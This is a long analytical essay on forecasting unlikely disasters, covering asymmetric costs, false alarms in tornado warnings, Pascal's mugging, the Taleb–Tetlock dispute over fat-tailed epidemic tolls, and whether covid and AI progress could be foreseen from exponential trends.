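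His case for household supplies and prominent warnings still holds, because both take little money or effort. His case for closing cities on a 10% chance is incomplete without the missing estimates. His own practical advice was more selective. In *Coronavirus*, a Slate Star Codex post from 2 March 2020, he recommended storing food but thought readers probably wouldn't need stored water or a generator, since Wuhan had kept its water and electricity throughout.

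### Asymmetric costs and the stated forecast

Planners often need a quantity, such as the number of ventilators to order. Suppose each missing ventilator does nine times as much harm as each surplus one. If a planner raises her order by one, she prevents 9 units of harm if the true need turns out to be higher and adds 1 unit if it doesn't. She should keep raising the order until nine times the chance of a higher need equals the chance of a lower one. This happens when the chance of a higher need is 10%, so her best order is the 90th percentile, the level that the true need has a 90% chance of staying below. In general, if each unit of under-prediction does harm u and each unit of over-prediction does harm o, the best number is the level that the true value has a u/(u + o) chance of staying below. When u and o are equal, that is the median.

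On 25 March 2020 the superforecaster Tom Liptay estimated that there would be about 12,000 American covid deaths by 13 April, with an 80% chance of between 3,000 and 50,000, according to UnHerd. If he left 10% on either side, 50,000 was his 90th percentile. The actual number was 22,108. If each death an official failed to prepare for did 9 units of harm, and each one prepared for unnecessarily did 1, preparing for 12,000 deaths would have fallen short by 10,108 and done 90,972 units of harm. Preparing for 50,000 would have overshot by 27,892 and done 27,892 units, less than a third as much, even though 50,000 was further from the actual number. Liptay thought governments should prepare for the "95% outcome" instead of the 50% one, which makes sense if falling short is nineteen times as bad as overshooting.

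This doesn't mean he should have announced 50,000 as his forecast. Readers who saw only that number could not have known whether he thought 50,000 deaths were likely, or thought 12,000 were likely and feared a shortage. A hospital manager who took it for his best estimate might have added her own safety margin to a number that already included one.

Probabilities have the same problem. Suppose a forecaster believes 3% but announces 10% because missing a disaster would be worse than a false alarm. A household that only needs to buy extra pasta would have acted at 3% anyway, but a factory that should close only if the probability is above 5% now closes when it shouldn't. The exaggeration also worsens the forecaster's expected Brier score by 0.0049. When the American health secretary made a flat prediction about swine flu in 1976, the White House could not tell from it that most of the advisory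 committee thought a pandemic unlikely.

A forecaster who gives an honest probability lets each listener decide how high a chance calls for action. Ugarov (2023), in *Lives Saved versus Time Lost*, estimated the benefit of doing this for American tornado warnings, which are currently either issued or not. He surveyed more than a thousand people about what they would do at home at various probabilities of a tornado. By his calculation, a standard warning implies a chance of roughly 35% that a tornado will strike within ten miles. Among his online respondents, 59% said they would do something at 10%, even if only look for more information, while others would wait for a higher chance.

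Ugarov estimates that tornado warnings with probabilities would save the country $76 million a year more than the present ones if everyone's time were equally valuable, and $139 million more if its value varies from person to person. The second figure is larger because people with more to lose by sheltering could wait until the danger was greater. Both figures are based on what people said they would do, and Ugarov surveyed people in states where tornadoes are common and residents have had practice with warnings.

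Sometimes a forecaster has to choose on other people's behalf. A siren is either on or off, so its operator has to set one threshold for the whole town. But setting it means weighing the harm of false alarms against the harm of missed disasters, which is separate from estimating the probability, and the operator can publish both the threshold and the probability. Piper similarly wrote that a nightmare was unlikely and separately told people to prepare for one.

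### False alarms and trust

Precautions against unlikely disasters usually turn out to be unnecessary. If the threshold for acting is 2%, a precaution that only just meets it will be unnecessary 49 times in 50. Taking it is still reasonable, because with the figures in the table, fifty such precautions cost 50 and prevent a loss of 50. But the public sees the 49 that were unnecessary. The UnHerd essay suggests that governments and the media keep quiet about 10% chances because they would look stupid nine times out of ten.

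Wasted precautions take time and money, which belong in C. A more serious worry is that false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings. The best evidence on this also comes from tornadoes. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Simmons and Sutter compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 with the local false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado followed. Holding other factors constant, tornadoes killed and injured more people in places with a higher ratio. An increase of one standard deviation, a measure of how much the ratio typically varied, raised expected deaths by between 12% and 29% and expected injuries by between 14% and 32%. Earlier researchers had found little sign that false alarms did any harm.

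These are comparisons between places, so they don't show whether individuals ignored a warning because earlier ones had been false. Anecdotes suggest that some people do. Schneier (2012), in *The Problem of False Alarms*, quotes a writer named Smith on Joplin, Missouri, where a tornado killed more than 150 people in 2011. Smith believed that residents had been learning from the frequent sirens not to act.

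Issuing fewer tornado warnings reduces false alarms but also shortens warning times. Simmons and Sutter found that these had effects of about the same size on casualties, and concluded that the National Weather Service could not save lives by accepting shorter warning times for fewer false alarms, or the reverse. Forecasters have since raised their threshold for issuing a warning, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Simmons told the newspaper that he saw merit in cutting false alarms, though by his own earlier estimate the harm from shorter warning times should roughly cancel the benefit.

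The loss of trust can go into the rule for acting. Suppose a false alarm does damage D to the response to later warnings, on top of the cost of the precaution. D arises only if no disaster comes, so the threshold becomes

$$p \;>\; \frac{C+D}{eL+D}.$$

If D is 1, equal to the cost of the precaution, the threshold in the earlier example rises from 2% to 3.9%. The forecaster who gave a 10% chance of disaster should still act, but the one who gave 3% no longer should. So when the precaution is a public alarm that officials will need to raise again, the exact probability matters more than Alexander allows.

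It is hard to say how large D would be for a pandemic. People in tornado country may hear several warnings a year and can learn to ignore them, while pandemic warnings come years apart. Even with tornadoes, the damage from a false alarm depends partly on what people were told. Ugarov cites an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) in which giving people probabilities reduced the "cry wolf" effect. Someone told of a 10% chance has less reason to feel misled when nothing happens than someone told to expect a catastrophe.

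### Pascal's mugging

The threshold C/(eL) shrinks toward zero as the possible loss grows, so a large enough imagined disaster would seem to justify any precaution, however unlikely the disaster is. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet. He says that if you hand it over, he will use magic powers to save a trillion people who would otherwise die. You are almost sure he is lying. But if the wallet holds $100 and you value a life at $1 million, under the rule you should hand it over unless the chance that he is honest is below one in ten quadrillion. If you think the chance is lower than that, he can promise to save more people.

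Covid in February 2020 was very different from the mugger's case. A chance of 3% or 10% is well within the range at which people insure their houses, and there were past pandemics to compare it with. Forecasters can also test their calibration at such probabilities, which nobody can do at one in ten quadrillion. A person can accept the argument for preparing and still refuse to hand over the wallet, but then has to explain why the mugger's version of the argument fails.

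One explanation is that a larger claim should be less believable. If you become half as confident each time the stranger doubles the number of lives, the expected loss never increases. This is reasonable for threats that may be invented, since a liar can say "a trillion" as easily as "a billion", but it is less useful for an asteroid, whose size astronomers can measure. Another explanation is that e may be zero or even negative, because without evidence about how the stranger's powers work, you have no reason to think that paying him would save those people rather than harm them.

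Some people would change the rule instead. They could cap how much any loss counts. This keeps the threshold above zero, but a disaster twice as large as the cap would count as no worse than one that just reached it. Or they could ignore every probability below some cutoff, such as one in a million. But a thousand separate risks could each fall just below that cutoff and together add up to a chance of nearly one in a thousand.

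Alexander's example of cryonics could easily become a Pascal's mugging. If the chance of eternal life is 12%, paying to be frozen may be a good deal. He concedes that 12% and 15% may both be much too high. By the mugger's reasoning, someone who placed unlimited value on eternal life would have to sign up even if the chance were one in a billion.

Zucker applies Alexander's argument to artificial intelligence. He thinks even a modest probability of change as great as the Industrial Revolution and the Enlightenment combined should dominate planning. He quotes Metaculus forecasts for 2050 that give a 10% chance that AI progress fizzles out, 30% and 18% chances of two broadly good outcomes, a 30% chance that governments and companies use AI to concentrate power, and a 12% chance that AI causes human extinction. Individual estimates of the chance of extinction range from under 1% to nearly 99%,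 but 12%, like the 10% chance of a pandemic, is too high to dismiss as a Pascal's mugging.

In a footnote, however, Zucker goes further and says that even a very low probability of either bad outcome would be reason to try to make AI fizzle by political means, if that were possible. He doesn't mention that a deliberate fizzle would also give up the two good outcomes, which the same forecasters gave a combined probability of 48%.

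## The view that a yes-or-no probability is the wrong thing to forecast

The rule for acting on a small chance of disaster uses two numbers, the probability and the loss. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader and the author of *The Black Swan*, thinks forecasters neglect the loss. Pandemics, wars and market crashes vary so much in size that no single figure can represent the loss, so a probability alone leaves out most of what determines the harm.

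Taleb agrees that unlikely events can be worth acting on. In Edge in 2008, he wrote that a publisher may expect a book to flop and still be happy to publish it, because of the small chance of a huge success. He also argues that a forecast can come true and still be a poor guide to action. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2020), he retells a story about a trader who tells his manager that the market will probably rise. The manager loses his temper when he discovers that the trader has bet on a fall. But the trader has not contradicted himself. If the market has a 70% chance of rising 1% and a 30% chance of falling 10%, it will probably rise, but it will lose 2.3% on average.

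Morgan Stanley made the opposite mistake in 2007. It tried to protect itself against a "collapse" in property, but took a position that gained from a mild decline and lost from a steep one. When the collapse came, the bank lost $10 billion by Taleb's account. He compares a forecast of "collapse" or "disaster" to health insurance that pays the same lump sum to anyone who is "very ill", whatever the illness.

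### The Pareto tail

For some quantities, a yes-or-no probability would lose little information. People's heights, for example, roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. If 1% of cases in a normal distribution exceed a threshold, those cases are on average only about 15% further from the middle than the threshold is, so anyone who knows the threshold knows roughly how large they are.

A heavy tail has no such typical size. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an event X is larger than x is

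$$P(X>x)=\left(\frac{m}{x}\right)^{a},\qquad x\ge m,$$

where m is the smallest possible size and a is the tail exponent. Doubling the size divides the chance by 2 to the power a, so a smaller exponent means a heavier tail. The average size of the events above a threshold K is K itself plus the average amount by which they exceed it:

$$K+\int_K^\infty\left(\frac{K}{x}\right)^{a}dx \;=\; K+\frac{K}{a-1}\;=\;\frac{aK}{a-1},\qquad a>1.$$

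Suppose K is one million deaths and a forecaster correctly gives a 1% chance of passing it.

| Tail exponent a | Average event beyond K | Expected deaths from such events |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5K | 15,000 |
| 2 | 2K | 20,000 |
| 1.16 | 7.25K | 72,500 |
| 1.1 | 11K | 110,000 |
| 1 or less | no finite average | no finite number |

An exponent a of 1.16 corresponds to the 80/20 rule, under which a fifth of the people own four fifths of the land. Two forecasters who both say 1% get the same Brier score for the same yes-or-no outcome, even if a is 2 for one and the other faces five and a half times as many expected deaths. When a is 1 or less, the average of past events never settles, because a large enough event eventually pulls it up again.

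The probability of a disaster can even fall while the expected harm from it rises, so a forecaster who correctly lowers the probability can sound reassuring when the danger has grown. Taleb gives an example using the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. Suppose epidemics kill a million people on average, and the spread of the logarithm rises from 1 to 3 while that average stays the same. The chance that an epidemic kills more than a million falls from 31% to 7%, but the average toll of those that do rises from 2.2 million to 14 million. After accounting for their probability, the expected deaths from these larger epidemics rise from about 690,000 to 930,000.

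### The death tolls of 72 epidemics

Contagion is a reason to expect heavy tails, because small differences in growth rates compound. If 100 cases grow by 10% a day, compounded continuously, there will be about 40,000 after sixty days. At 8% there will be 12,000, and at 12%, 134,000. The average of those last two figures is 73,000, nearly double the result at 10%. Death tolls can therefore have heavy tails even when growth rates do not, as Taleb (2020) points out in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*. If an epidemic's total growth r exceeds any level t with probability $e^{-at}$, its size $e^r$ exceeds x with probability $x^{-a}$, which is a Pareto tail.

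Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, looked for this pattern in 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people. Their list runs from the Plague of Athens in 429 BC to covid, which was then a few months old and which they recorded at 133,500 deaths. The median toll is 76,000 and the average is 4.9 million. The Black Death, the Plague of Justinian and the 1918 flu account for nearly three quarters of the deaths. Without the Black Death, the average would be 3 million.

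They fitted a heavy-tailed curve to the 25 epidemics that killed roughly 200,000 people or more, and the result corresponds to a tail exponent of about 0.62. That exponent implies an infinite average death toll, which is impossible because no disease can kill more people than are alive. They therefore stretched the scale so that the world's population, 7.7 billion, sat at infinity, fitted the curve on that scale, and converted the result back. This gave an average of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics above the threshold, compared with 13.9 million in the raw data.

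Twenty-five epidemics are not many to fit a curve to. Cirillo and Taleb estimate the reciprocal of the exponent at 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52. That is only 1.2 standard errors above 1, and below 1 the average would be finite. They concede in a footnote that more data might make the average finite, but argue that it would still be too erratic to rely on. The result held when they randomly altered every toll by up to 20%, and when they dropped up to seven epidemics at a time. But these tests mostly address mistakes in the historical record, and 20% is modest when estimates for the 1918 flu run from 17 to 100 million. The estimate varied by only 0.10 across the altered copies. The standard error is much larger because there are so few big epidemics, and retesting the same list can't reduce it.

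Corral (2020) reanalysed the list in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* and found that a log-normal distribution, which has a finite average, fits it equally well. When he simulated 72 epidemics from that distribution, the usual diagnostic graphs looked the same as those for the real epidemics. In his tests, a Pareto tail did as well as the log-normal only for the 21 largest epidemics, those above about 350,000 deaths. The Pareto exponent also kept rising as he raised the cut-off, as it would if the data were log-normal.

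This is a good objection to the claim of an infinite average, but it does little to support using an ordinary average. Corral's fitted values imply an average of about 25 million deaths per epidemic, five times the average on the list. More than half of that figure comes from imaginary epidemics that kill more people than there are on Earth. So under either curve, the expected toll depends mainly on events nobody has seen.

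### From a joint paper to a quarrel

Taleb and Tetlock began on the same side. In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013), they distinguished yes-or-no "binary" predictions from "vanilla" exposures, an options-trading term for gains and losses that can take many values. They warned that people often confuse the two, and that using binary bets to protect against vanilla exposures can be disastrous. Their example, from the opening pages reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, is the First World War. A few observers saw that the great powers might fight, but almost no one foresaw that the war would kill 20 million people and set the stage for another that killed 60 million more.

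The collaboration broke down. Tetlock later blamed Taleb's manners on Twitter, but he also described a substantive disagreement. He argued that nobody can prepare for every threat, so somebody has to put probabilities on extreme risks in order to set priorities.

The argument resurfaced during covid, when Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) wrote *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* in response to the epidemiologist John Ioannidis, who had complained that governments were acting without reliable data. They argued that a variable with an exponent of 1 or less is "simply not forecastable", since its average doesn't exist, and that variables with exponents up to 2.5 are unforecastable in practice. For the 80/20 distribution, it would take about a hundred trillion observations to estimate the average as accurately as thirty observations do for a bell curve. In their view, people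 who issued single-number covid forecasts and people who mocked those forecasts for being wrong had both misunderstood the problem.

They conceded that the probability of passing a threshold can still be forecast, and that the Brier score suits such forecasts. They thought this explained why forecasters choose threshold questions, and they called the result "the 'superforecasting' masquerade", because a risk manager can learn nothing from a good record on thresholds about the losses beyond them. For risks that multiply and can threaten everyone, they proposed taking precautions until there is evidence of no harm, rather than waiting for evidence of harm before acting. They limited this rule to such risks because, they said, some risk claims are frivolous, just as some lawsuits are.

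Tetlock, Lu and Mellers answered in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) that the tournaments were meant to improve intelligence analysts' judgements on questions that would soon have answers, not to estimate the tails of distributions. Over four years and more than 400 questions, the superforecasting programme's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than its competitors'. The three researchers also pointed out that Taleb had praised Tetlock's earlier study, which also used Brier scores, for showing that experts were bad at forecasting.

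Their main argument was that the two programmes do different jobs. At any given level of skill, catching more threats means raising more false alarms, but a more skilled forecaster can catch the same share of threats with fewer false alarms. In their illustration, superforecasters and ordinary forecasters both catch half of the real threats, but superforecasters raise the alarm in 16% of the harmless cases and ordinary forecasters in 31%. How sensitive to make the alarm is a separate decision, and Taleb's programme amounts to setting it to go off easily.

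That is fair, but their own figures show that skill matters least at the high detection rates Taleb wants. To catch 99% of real threats, superforecasters must raise the alarm in 90% of harmless cases and ordinary forecasters in 96%, so the advantage shrinks from 15 points to 6. These curves are also rough approximations for questions whose answers lay between 10% and 90%. Tetlock and colleagues admitted that nobody had tested superforecasters on extreme risks, and that there are sound statistical reasons to expect their methods to help less as events get rarer.

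They argued more forcefully that dismissing a claim as frivolous requires judging it improbable. Without that judgement, anybody with a vivid enough story could veto genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider, and a formula for heavy tails doesn't define how implausible the story must be before sensible people ignore it.

Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, denied that the 2013 paper had called the two approaches complementary. Taleb understood it to say the exact opposite, and gave this as his reason for staying out of the government tournament. The 2013 abstract warns against confusing the approaches, which fits his reading better than Tetlock's, but it does not call tournaments useless. *The Probability Conflation* splits the expected harm from events beyond a threshold K into two parts. One is K times the probability of passing it, and the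 other is the harm added by overshooting K. With a heavy tail, the second part can be much larger than the first, and with a tail exponent of 1.1 it is ten times as large.

They also showed how errors in probabilities can grow when converted into sizes. Suppose a planner wants to know the epidemic size that has a 1% chance of being exceeded, and the forecaster's probabilities are off by a factor of 2. The planner's answer will be off by a factor of 1.4 when a is 2, and by a factor of 3 when a is 0.62.

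From this they concluded that being good at predicting the probability gives no information about the harm, but their own formula doesn't support so strong a claim. If the shape of the tail stays the same, raising the probability from 1% to 10% multiplies the expected harm by ten, whatever the exponent, as long as the average exists. It always exists for epidemic deaths, because they can't exceed the world's population. The probability is useless only if the shape changes enough to cancel out the change in probability, as it did in the log-normal example. Taleb has a convincing case for the weaker claim that the probability is not enough.

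The two sides also disagreed about whether better probabilities would change what anyone does. Taleb and colleagues asked what difference it would make to refine an estimate of the chance of conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%. Tetlock and colleagues had asked what a prudent president would have done in late 2019 on learning that the chance of a pandemic was 10% rather than 1%. Each example favours the side that chose it, because a rise from 1% to 10% makes many more precautions worth taking than a rise from 15% to 17%.

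### Asking about several thresholds

One compromise is to ask yes-or-no questions about several thresholds. The superforecasters gave a 3% probability to more than 200,000 reported cases, and that forecast would have scored the same whether the count reached 201,000 or 20 million. A second question, about whether the count would exceed two million, would have distinguished those outcomes.

Two probabilities imply a tail exponent, a. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of more than one million deaths and a 1% chance of more than ten million. The probability falls tenfold when the death toll rises tenfold, so a is 1. If the second probability were 0.5%, a would be 1.3, and the average epidemic above a million deaths would kill 4.3 million people. If it were 2%, a would be 0.7, and the average would be infinite unless deaths were capped.

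Taleb objects that copying an open-ended loss exactly takes an infinite series of yes-or-no bets. For deaths, sixteen are enough for an approximation. If the thresholds start at 200,000 deaths and double each time, the sixteenth is about 6.6 billion, the last below the world's population. Correct probabilities for all sixteen would give the expected deaths from epidemics above 200,000 to within a factor of two. Tetlock and colleagues accept that extreme risks call for something like this. They suggest asking forecasters for whole distributions and penalizing them severely for dismissing an extreme event.

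The form of the question can therefore be fixed, but the forecasts still have to be checked. With an exponent of 0.62, each doubling of the threshold makes an epidemic about a third less likely to reach it but twice as deadly, so each step up the ladder contributes 30% more expected deaths than the one below. The questions about the highest thresholds therefore matter most, but they nearly always resolve "no". Only one epidemic on Cirillo and Taleb's list killed more than 100 million people, and it was in the fourteenth century, so a forecaster could be wrong about that threshold by a factor of ten for a whole career without anybody noticing.

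Statisticians who fit tails to historical data partly avoid this problem, because they can use every large epidemic to estimate the tail's shape and then extrapolate. But they are extrapolating from about two dozen cases, and Corral got a different curve from the same cases.

### What an estimate without a date is good for

Taleb and colleagues point to the Netherlands, which builds its dykes for extreme sea levels, including levels higher than any on record, rather than for average ones. The dykes are always in place, so nobody needs to know the year of the flood. The same is true of stockpiles of masks, spare hospital capacity and laboratories that monitor for new viruses.

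Even so, someone deciding how much to spend on such things needs to know how often the money will be useful, which a curve of sizes doesn't show. The 25 large epidemics on Cirillo and Taleb's list come to about one a century over the whole period. Six of them began after 1900, and this higher rate of about one every twenty years is probably due to patchy early records and smaller populations in the past. Five of the 25, or a fifth, killed more than ten million people. Applying that share to both rates puts the yearly chance of such an epidemic roughly between 0.2% and 1%. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo think the danger is greater now than history suggests because modern travel spreads diseases further, in which case even the higher figure may be too low.

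This is a wide range, but a government could plan with it. It is also a probability that a threshold will be passed. Taleb would rightly add the average loss beyond the threshold, as insurers do, but he would still need the probability, because choosing the height of a dyke means choosing how often the sea will come over it.

An undated estimate is much less useful to a health minister who has just heard about twenty cases of a new disease. The minister wants to know whether this outbreak will be like covid or like SARS and MERS, and the curve is the same either way. SARS and MERS are missing from the list because neither had killed 1,000 people.

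Taleb's answer is to act at once, while stopping the disease is still cheap, rather than wait for better data. That may well be right for travel restrictions or contact tracing in the first weeks. But the virus at Fort Dix in 1976 was also new and spreading between people, so his rule applies there too, and it doesn't help decide whether to stockpile the vaccine or vaccinate the whole country. A dated forecast, such as the probability that the virus would appear outside New Jersey by July, would have helped the officials more.

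## The view that the outcome could be seen from trends

Some people think most extraordinary outcomes can be foreseen from trends. A health minister who hears of twenty cases of a new disease, for example, can watch how fast the cases multiply, even though she can't predict the outbreak's course from past death tolls. They argue that anyone who took the growth rate seriously and understood what was driving it could have seen covid or rapid AI progress coming before governments, markets and newspapers reacted.

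In September 2025, Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the "timing and scale" of the pandemic had been obvious from exponential trends long before politicians and journalists accepted it, according to PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*. He thought people who said AI progress was stalling were making the same mistake.

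### What the growth of covid implied

WHO had counted 75,748 cases by 20 February 2020, 74,675 of them in China, where the outbreak was already slowing. A rough test is to assume that China had no further cases and that the 1,073 cases elsewhere kept doubling at a steady rate.

| Cases outside China double every | Worldwide total on 20 March | Total passes 200,000 on |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 947,000 | 12 March |
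| 4 days | 238,000 | 19 March |
| 5 days | 134,000 | 26 March |
| 6 days | 105,000 | 2 April |
| 7 days | 94,000 | 9 April |

The superforecasters had to predict whether the total would pass 200,000 by 20 March. It would if cases doubled every four days, but not if they doubled every five. Nobody could have measured the doubling time that precisely from 1,073 cases, more than half of them on one ship, so Schrittwieser is wrong about the timing. But if growth continues, even a large mistake about its speed changes only the date of the disaster. In the slowest scenario, the total still passes 200,000 by 9 April and two million about four weeks later.

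The hard part was judging whether growth would continue. It had not continued in China, and in 2014 CDC's projection for Liberia came out 28 times too high because Ebola stopped spreading as it had been. Early case counts can't settle the matter. A simple model of an epidemic that eventually runs out of people to infect is the logistic curve, whose growth rate at any moment is

$$r\left(1-\frac{N}{K}\right),$$

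where r is the initial growth rate, N the number of people infected so far and K the final number. When N is 1% of K, the epidemic is still growing at 99% of its initial rate. When N is a hundredth of 1% of K, it is growing at 99.99%. No real data could tell these apart, although one epidemic will grow a hundredfold and the other ten thousandfold.

A forecaster therefore needs a causal explanation as well as a trend. Tufekci had one in February 2020, when she pointed out that health officials would miss many of the mild cases. That was a reason to expect the virus to keep spreading outside China, and it didn't depend on the exact doubling time.

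Investors had strong incentives to anticipate the pandemic, but they were slow to do so. On 5 February, an economist writing for Econlib contrasted the experts who expected a pandemic with the calm stock market. He claimed no strong opinion, but he kept his shares and later wrote, "I was wrong." Even after prices began to fall, traders underestimated the danger. Cheng (2020) studied futures on the VIX, an index of how much investors expect share prices to swing. Buyers usually pay more than a fair price for protection. For more than two weeks from 24 February, they paid less than a statistical forecast implied.

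Trading on the correct view would still have been difficult. Aaronson later wished he had answered his friend's question of 4 February by telling him to sell all his stock, but the market rose to a record high on 12 February, so this advice would have looked foolish for a while. The Econlib economist had doubted leading specialists in infectious disease, and in this case someone who ignored growth curves but listened to them would have reached the same conclusion.

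### Larger models and more computing power

For AI, the mechanism is scaling. According to the scaling hypothesis, a neural network of fairly simple design keeps gaining abilities as its builders make it larger and train it on more data with more computing power. If so, people can forecast progress by estimating how much bigger the next systems will be, without guessing what anyone will invent.

In *Scaling hypothesis revisited*, the writer Gwern, an early advocate of the hypothesis, describes how small earlier research looks now. Gwern recalls papers in which researchers called the smallest version of GPT-2 "massively pretrained", treated a million sentences as a huge dataset, or boasted of training networks twenty layers deep. Researchers used to build systems with a dozen components for a small gain on one task. Some of these specialties, such as rewriting text in a different style, have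 almost disappeared because large general models now do the job.

Steady gains can look sudden to users. Suppose a task has a hundred steps and a mistake at any step ruins it. A system that makes mistakes on 4% of steps will finish the task less than 2% of the time. If its builders halve the error rate three times, the success rate rises to 13%, then 37%, then 61%. Someone who gave up on the first version would be astonished by the fourth, even though the error rate halved each time. Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* attributes people's repeated underestimates of AI to "exponential blindness" and compares these people to beachgoers who carry on as usual after the sea has gone out unnaturally far.

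But people who extrapolate must also choose where the trend begins, just as people who use base rates must choose which past cases to count. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks they can complete half the time, judged by how long the tasks take skilled people. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports that this length has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. At the first rate, the length grows 3.6-fold in a year, and at the second 17-fold. So two people using the same measurements could make forecasts for the next year that differ by a factor of nearly five.

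### Dylan Matthews changes his mind

In 2015 Dylan Matthews, then a journalist at Vox, went to a conference of effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. He knew them mainly for funding malaria nets and campaigning against caging hens, and was surprised that most of them were talking about the danger of AI. He wrote an article saying he feared that speculation about a technology that didn't exist was distracting a movement that could help the world's poorest people. In 2026 Matthews wrote that he had obviously been wrong.

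He blames two rules of thumb. One was that mainstream institutions would notice anything important. If the danger were real, he thought, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings, as climate scientists do, and banks and insurers would be preparing for it. They weren't, so he concluded there was little to worry about. The other was a distaste for futurism. He could take self-driving cars seriously because companies were already testing them, but the idea of a machine that could outsmart people seemed frivolous to him.

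The institutions' silence was evidence against the danger only to the extent that they would have spoken up if it had been real. Suppose Matthews had started with a 20% chance that AI would transform society, and that institutions never raise the alarm over something unimportant. If they had an 80% chance of speaking up about something important, their silence should have lowered his estimate to about 5%. If they had only a 10% chance, his estimate should have fallen only to about 18%. He now thinks institutions are worse at prediction than he assumed, or have little incentive to try, and he points out that businesses were unprepared for covid too.

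Matthews credits the people he met with being open to the possibility that AI would improve quickly and might matter enormously. He doesn't fault himself for not adopting their exact views, which differed then and still do. Several of them later staked their careers on that possibility. Chris Olah, then at Google, helped found Anthropic, and Buck Shlegeris, then a software engineer at PayPal, founded the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Amanda Askell, then a philosophy student, now shapes the personality of Anthropic's model Claude.

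Matthews's story is better evidence for keeping an open mind than for following trends. When he went to the conference in the summer of 2015, OpenAI did not exist and researchers had not yet invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, so there was no record of large language models to extrapolate from. As Matthews says, the case for transformative AI had to rest largely on abstract reasoning, which he distrusted and still considers hazardous. He mentions the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists whose predictions went badly wrong.

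Matthews also chose his examples after learning how things turned out. He met many people at the conference and says he can't remember them all. The three he names became prominent because AI did, and he leaves out anyone there who staked a career on something that failed. Even among those three, two were not yet working full-time on AI safety in 2015. Matthews now works for the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, which he first profiled as a reporter, so he is also praising a community he has since joined.

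He also trusts these people because some of them have since made accurate short-range forecasts. He notes that even Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 report on AI struck many readers as wildly aggressive, projected only $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, while the actual figure was heading for $650–700 billion. But Matthews hasn't adopted all their views. In 2015 he would have dismissed a prediction of 30% annual economic growth, and now he is extremely sceptical but willing to listen.

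### February 2020 and February 2026

In the most widely read statement of this view, *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) asked readers to remember the weeks before the lockdowns. He wrote that AI was in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than covid. Matt Shumer, who runs a company that sells AI writing tools, said he was no longer needed for the technical work of his job. He would describe an app in plain English, leave for four hours, and return to find that the AI had written tens of thousands of lines of code, opened the app, tested it and fixed the problems it found. He expected people in law, finance and medicine to have the same experience within one to five years.

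Malik (2026) reports in *Living in the Petri Dish of the Future* that the essay had over 75 million views within days. Many of its critics accepted that AI was improving fast. In *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Matt Shumer got right*, Chilson and Frazier (2026) agreed that AI could complete long and complex tasks at record speed, but called the essay's tone and other conclusions irresponsible.

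The rise of AI resembles the spread of covid in early 2020 in some respects. In both cases something was doubling while most people paid little attention, and many of them relied on outdated information. Shumer points out that free AI products were over a year behind the paid ones, so people who had tried only the free versions were judging old technology. Insiders were also alarmed in both cases. Shumer cites a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. But Amodei's company sells AI, so unlike the health officials who warned about covid, he has a stake in the subject of his warning.

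Coogan, in *AI Is Not Covid*, objects that covid cases followed a logistic curve, not an exponential one, because the virus would eventually run out of people to infect. This is true, but it would have offered little reassurance in February 2020, when one person in 100,000 was a confirmed case. His better objection is that AI will affect people unevenly. Anyone could catch covid, but a surgeon's patients still want her to operate, and a schoolteacher's work is several steps removed from software. Coogan expects many separate S-shaped curves, with bottlenecks and time to adjust.

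Adoption may be the biggest difference between a virus and AI. A virus spreads without anyone's permission, but Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, observes that AI has to pass through markets, regulation, procurement and liability rules. Electricity took fifty years to transform manufacturing, and Weeks, in *Fact checking AI claims*, adds that Morgan Stanley took two years to go from a pilot to a full rollout of an AI assistant for its financial advisers. She also cites a PwC survey of chief executives in which 56% of companies investing in AI reported no return and only 12% reported both higher revenue and lower costs.

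Shumer had partly allowed for this. He said the ability to cause massive disruption could arrive by the end of 2026 but would take time to "ripple through the economy". But he opened with three weeks in which "the entire world changed", so readers could reasonably expect something just as abrupt. He also wrote that people in his industry were only reporting what had happened in their own jobs, not making predictions, but his claim that lawyers and accountants are next is a prediction.

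Shumer has a commercial interest in being believed. He runs an AI company and invests in the industry, and in his essay he invites readers to follow his account for advice on which model to use. Malik recalls that in 2024 Shumer announced a model as the best open-source one in the world, then apologised for getting "ahead of himself" when independent researchers could not reproduce its results. But Malik adds that the essay's critics were also selling books, newsletters or reputations. Weeks herself directs AI communications at an insurance company. These interests are a reason to check the claims. The claims would be easier to check if they had dates and definitions.

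Public case counts settled the argument about covid within weeks, but Shumer never defines "massive disruption", so no particular date or statistic could prove him wrong. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Shumer could cite that gap, but the paper also found no widespread displacement, which Weeks could cite.

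Weeks also complains that the comparison makes scepticism feel like denial, because readers remember having been wrong about covid, a case in which the alarm turned out to be justified. In the months after the 1976 outbreak at Fort Dix, some people also thought the threat of a deadly pandemic was overblown, and the pandemic never came. Readers can't tell from that feeling alone whether an alarm will prove justified.

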